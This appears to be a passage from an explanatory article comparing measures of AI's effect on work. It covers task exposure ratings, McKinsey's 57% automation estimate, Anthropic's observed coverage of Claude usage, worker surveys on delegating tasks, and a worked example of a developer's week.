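Ratings of single tasks are also unreliable. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks, but each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree on about 75%. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the same rating to only about a third of the tasks that people rated as directly exposed. Agreement was much higher for exposure of either kind, and higher still for whole occupations, where errors in single ratings partly cancel out. The ratings are therefore more useful for ranking occupations than for deciding which tasks to hand over to AI.

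Most of the raters knew language models well but not the jobs. They often rated a general activity without seeing which occupation it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both cashing cheques in person as a casino cashier and e-mailing confirmations as an online merchant. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some results look odd, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

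### McKinsey's 57%

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Agents account for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. The estimate measures hours that technology could take over, not tasks that it could speed up. The researchers compared the skill level each task requires with what technologies can do, including in laboratory demonstrations.

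McKinsey's 44% figure for agents covers any machine that does non-physical work, including ordinary software, not just language models run in a loop. The 57% estimate is the lower of two expert scenarios, and the higher one gives 65%. Non-physical work makes up 65% of all hours and physical work 35%, so the lower estimate implies that machines could do about two thirds of non-physical work and a little over a third of physical work.

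Yee and colleagues also estimate that AI could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. This estimate uses a middle scenario for adoption and, unlike the 57%, assumes that organisations redesign whole workflows instead of automating single tasks. They stress that adoption may take decades, as it did with electricity, and that the 57% is not a forecast of job losses. The number of US radiologists, for example, grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024 while AI for reading images advanced rapidly.

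Technical estimates are a poor guide to what firms will find worthwhile, as newer work on robots shows. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates robots as able to do three quarters of physical tasks, about twice McKinsey's proportion, though mostly in limited settings. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling at the past rate, reaching 10% would take 40 years. AI agents don't need expensive bodies, so price should hold them back much less, but firms still have to pay people to check their work.

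### What "covered" means in Anthropic's comparison

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory combined the 2023 ratings with records of how people use the company's model, Claude. They call the result "observed exposure". The table gives some of the values behind their chart, as listed by Yanatma (2026) in *How AI will reshape work*.

| Occupation group | Rated as possible | Observed coverage |
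|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Office and administrative | 90.0% | 34.3% |
| Legal | 89.0% | 20.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | about 4% |
| Sales | 62.0% | 26.9% |

(The text of the study gives 33% for observed coverage in computing, not the chart's 35.8%.)

The 94% is probably the most generous of the three scores, which counts both kinds of exposed task in full. Massenkoff and McCrory describe their measure as β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software. But a β average of 94% would require chatbots alone to halve the time for at least 88% of computing work, and the 2023 raters put that share at about 15% for all occupations. If the chart does use the most generous score, "possible" means that AI, with software that may not exist yet, could at least halve the time a task takes.

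A task is *covered* if the raters considered it possible and Claude gets enough work-related use for it. A covered task counts fully if the use is fully automated and half if Claude only assists. The researchers average the results over each occupation, weighting tasks by the time they take, and then over each group of occupations, weighting by employment.

Coverage therefore doesn't measure how often AI does a task. Suppose 5% of programmers have Claude write their tests from start to finish, and that is enough use to pass the threshold. The task counts as fully covered, although the other 95% may still write every test by hand. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 74.5%, but this doesn't mean AI does three quarters of their work. Cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics are among the 30% of workers with no coverage.

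Coverage can also be too low. The records are from August and November 2025 and include only Claude, so a task that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot may not count. In January 2026 Anthropic tried a different measure that accounts for how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. By that measure, Claude still seemed able to do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design.

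Claude's usage records are also biased towards programmers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing accounts for 52% of conversations in Claude's business channel, while food preparation workers make up 8.8% of US employment but only 0.7% of conversations. A task that many programmers do can therefore pass a usage threshold much more easily than one that many cooks do, even if AI would help equally with both.

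The choice of usage data affects what researchers conclude about jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official projections of an occupation's employment growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for every ten additional points of coverage. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the usage data to match the US workforce, this relationship shrank by 45%. In another test, switching from data on Claude's consumer channel to data on its business channel reversed the sign of the relationship between coverage and past employment. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better evidence of how AI helps the people who use it than of how it replaces work across the economy.

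### What workers report

Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks from O\*NET. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so keen users of AI can't simply volunteer, and the survey can include people who never use it. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 20% of respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor.

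This is direct evidence that AI replaces some human work, but the 20% is a share of workers, not of hours worked. If each of those workers handed AI one task that used to take 5% of a colleague's hours, AI would have taken over about 1% of all hours. The most common task handed to AI was analyzing data, which 7.1% of respondents mentioned.

Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% reported handing it over fully or nearly fully. That was the highest figure of the ten tasks, and all the others were below 7%. The 10% is imprecise because only some of the respondents design software. If one in ten does, the 10% represents about 11 people.

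Workers seem to save time more often when they hand over more of a task. They reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. However, workers may hand over more of the work on tasks that AI is good at. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and this share was similar regardless of how much of the work AI did. Workers used about two thirds of AI's output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, since a worker can also accept a poor answer without noticing.

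A larger project from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities measures adoption in many more occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure ratings explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use between tasks. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of these tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it.

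Heavy users of AI think it can do much more of their work than usage records suggest. For its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed coverage for their occupations and lower than the 2023 ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put today's share about ten percentage points lower than beginners did, and many experienced workers said that AI lacks judgment and knowledge of their situation. They may know about parts of the job that beginners and outside raters miss. But the respondents were all regular Claude users, and only 12% were women, so their answers don't represent the workforce.

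### Which tasks workers want to hand over

How soon AI takes over a task can depend on whether workers want it to. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford University survey of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. Workers rated how much they would want AI to do each task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The researchers first asked them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and feared losing their jobs.

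The average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1% of tasks, but only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they would accept help with organising their work but not with creating it.

In the same study, 52 AI experts rated what AI could already do. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with what workers wanted, so the tasks workers would most like to hand over are often not the ones AI does best. Existing use didn't match workers' wishes either, as the ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation accounted for just 1.26% of Claude conversations in the winter of 2024–25.

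Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, from H1, where AI does the task alone, to H5, where a person is essential throughout. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In early 2025, the experts put most of a computer programmer's tasks at H1, but most of an IT project manager's at H4. More than a year later, however, only 10% of people who design software reported anything close to full handover to AI.

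That could mean adoption is slow or the experts were too optimistic. Shao and colleagues recruited AI researchers and developers, who know agents well but may not know what a programmer does all day. The workers knew their own jobs, but many had little idea what agents could do.

### One job, three percentages

The example below divides a 40-hour week for developers like the one at the online shop, and shows how the same job can produce very different figures. The hours and ratings are invented, but they follow the counting rules described above. Bug fixing counts as automated use, and writing code and reports counts as assisted use.

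| Task | Hours per week | Exposed hours | Covered hours | Hours of work AI completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Writing new code | 14 | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Writing reports | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Consulting customers and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning installations | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training users in person | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **38 (95%)** | **15 (38%)** | **4 (10%)** |

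Consulting and planning count as exposed because a rater could imagine software that halves the time they take, for example by recording meetings and drafting the plan. They aren't covered, because too few people use Claude for them.

The last column depends on how much work developers give to agents and how often the agents succeed. Developers give agents half of the bugs, and the agents fix 60% of those, so the entry for bugs is 6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 hours. They also give agents a fifth of the new code, where the agents succeed 50% of the time, and a quarter of the reports, where they succeed 80% of the time.

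The developers hand over 6.8 hours of work a week in total. If writing the requests and checking the results takes a quarter of that time, or 1.7 hours, they save 2.3 hours a week rather than four, which is about 6% of their time. A newspaper could correctly report that AI can speed up 95% of this job, covers 38% of it, does 10% of it or saves 6% of the time.

The published figures for computing follow the same order, at 94% for exposure, 36% for coverage and 10% for handover. The first two are shares of work and the third is a share of people, so subtracting one figure from another does not give a measure of unused potential.

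### Will the gap close?

Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed AI use to grow until it covers the tasks AI could do. The survey by Bick and colleagues gives this some support. If 40% of the people who do a task use AI for it, the technology is unlikely to be the only obstacle for the rest, because most of them could use the same models.

Reorganisation also takes time. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and they reported few layoffs but less hiring. All these companies had chosen to use Claude, so the interviews provide little evidence about why others haven't. Some obstacles may also be permanent. The 2023 raters judged that AI could help with authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it,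 and legal limits or required human checks could prevent it indefinitely.

The ratings clearly contain some information, since tasks that the raters considered impossible for AI make up about half of O\*NET but only 3% of Claude's use. 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet* reports that the technology columnist Christopher Mims considers the theoretical figures made up, which is too strong given this evidence. But the evidence mainly shows that the raters were good at spotting what AI can't do. They could still have been wrong about many of the tasks they called possible.

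The same usage data suggest that the raters were most likely to be wrong about tasks that need added software. Directly exposed tasks make up about 15% of all tasks and 68% of Claude's use. Tasks that need added software make up another 32% to 42% of tasks but only 29% of use, so on average each gets at most about a fifth as much use as a directly exposed task. The raters were guessing about software that mostly didn't exist in 2023. Some of it, including coding agents, now exists, and some may never work well enough.

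The ratings may be right about speed while greatly overstating how much work people could delegate. GPT-5.5 failed about three quarters of the Berkeley assignments, but a report that fails because one file is missing could still halve the time a person spends on the task. The ratings may also be too low for some tasks, because the raters assumed early-2023 models that could read at most 2,000 words at a time.

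In the example week, if the developers handed over all their bugs, code and reports and agents succeeded as often as now, AI would complete 13.8 hours of work, or about 35% of the week. If they handed over no more than now but agents always succeeded, AI would complete 6.8 hours, or 17%. Wider adoption would therefore add more here than better agents would. But people probably hand over the most suitable work first, so agents would fail more often on the rest and complete less than 35% of the week.

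Even if every worker adopted AI and every rating were correct, Massenkoff and McCrory's red area might not cover the blue. Suppose people used Claude for all the exposed computing work, but only as an assistant, so that it took over no complete tasks. Coverage would stop at about 47%, because assisted use counts as half. Computing is already at 36%, three quarters of the way to that limit. Coverage could go well beyond the limit only if people let AI do whole tasks, which depends on whether they can trust the results without redoing or closely checking the work.
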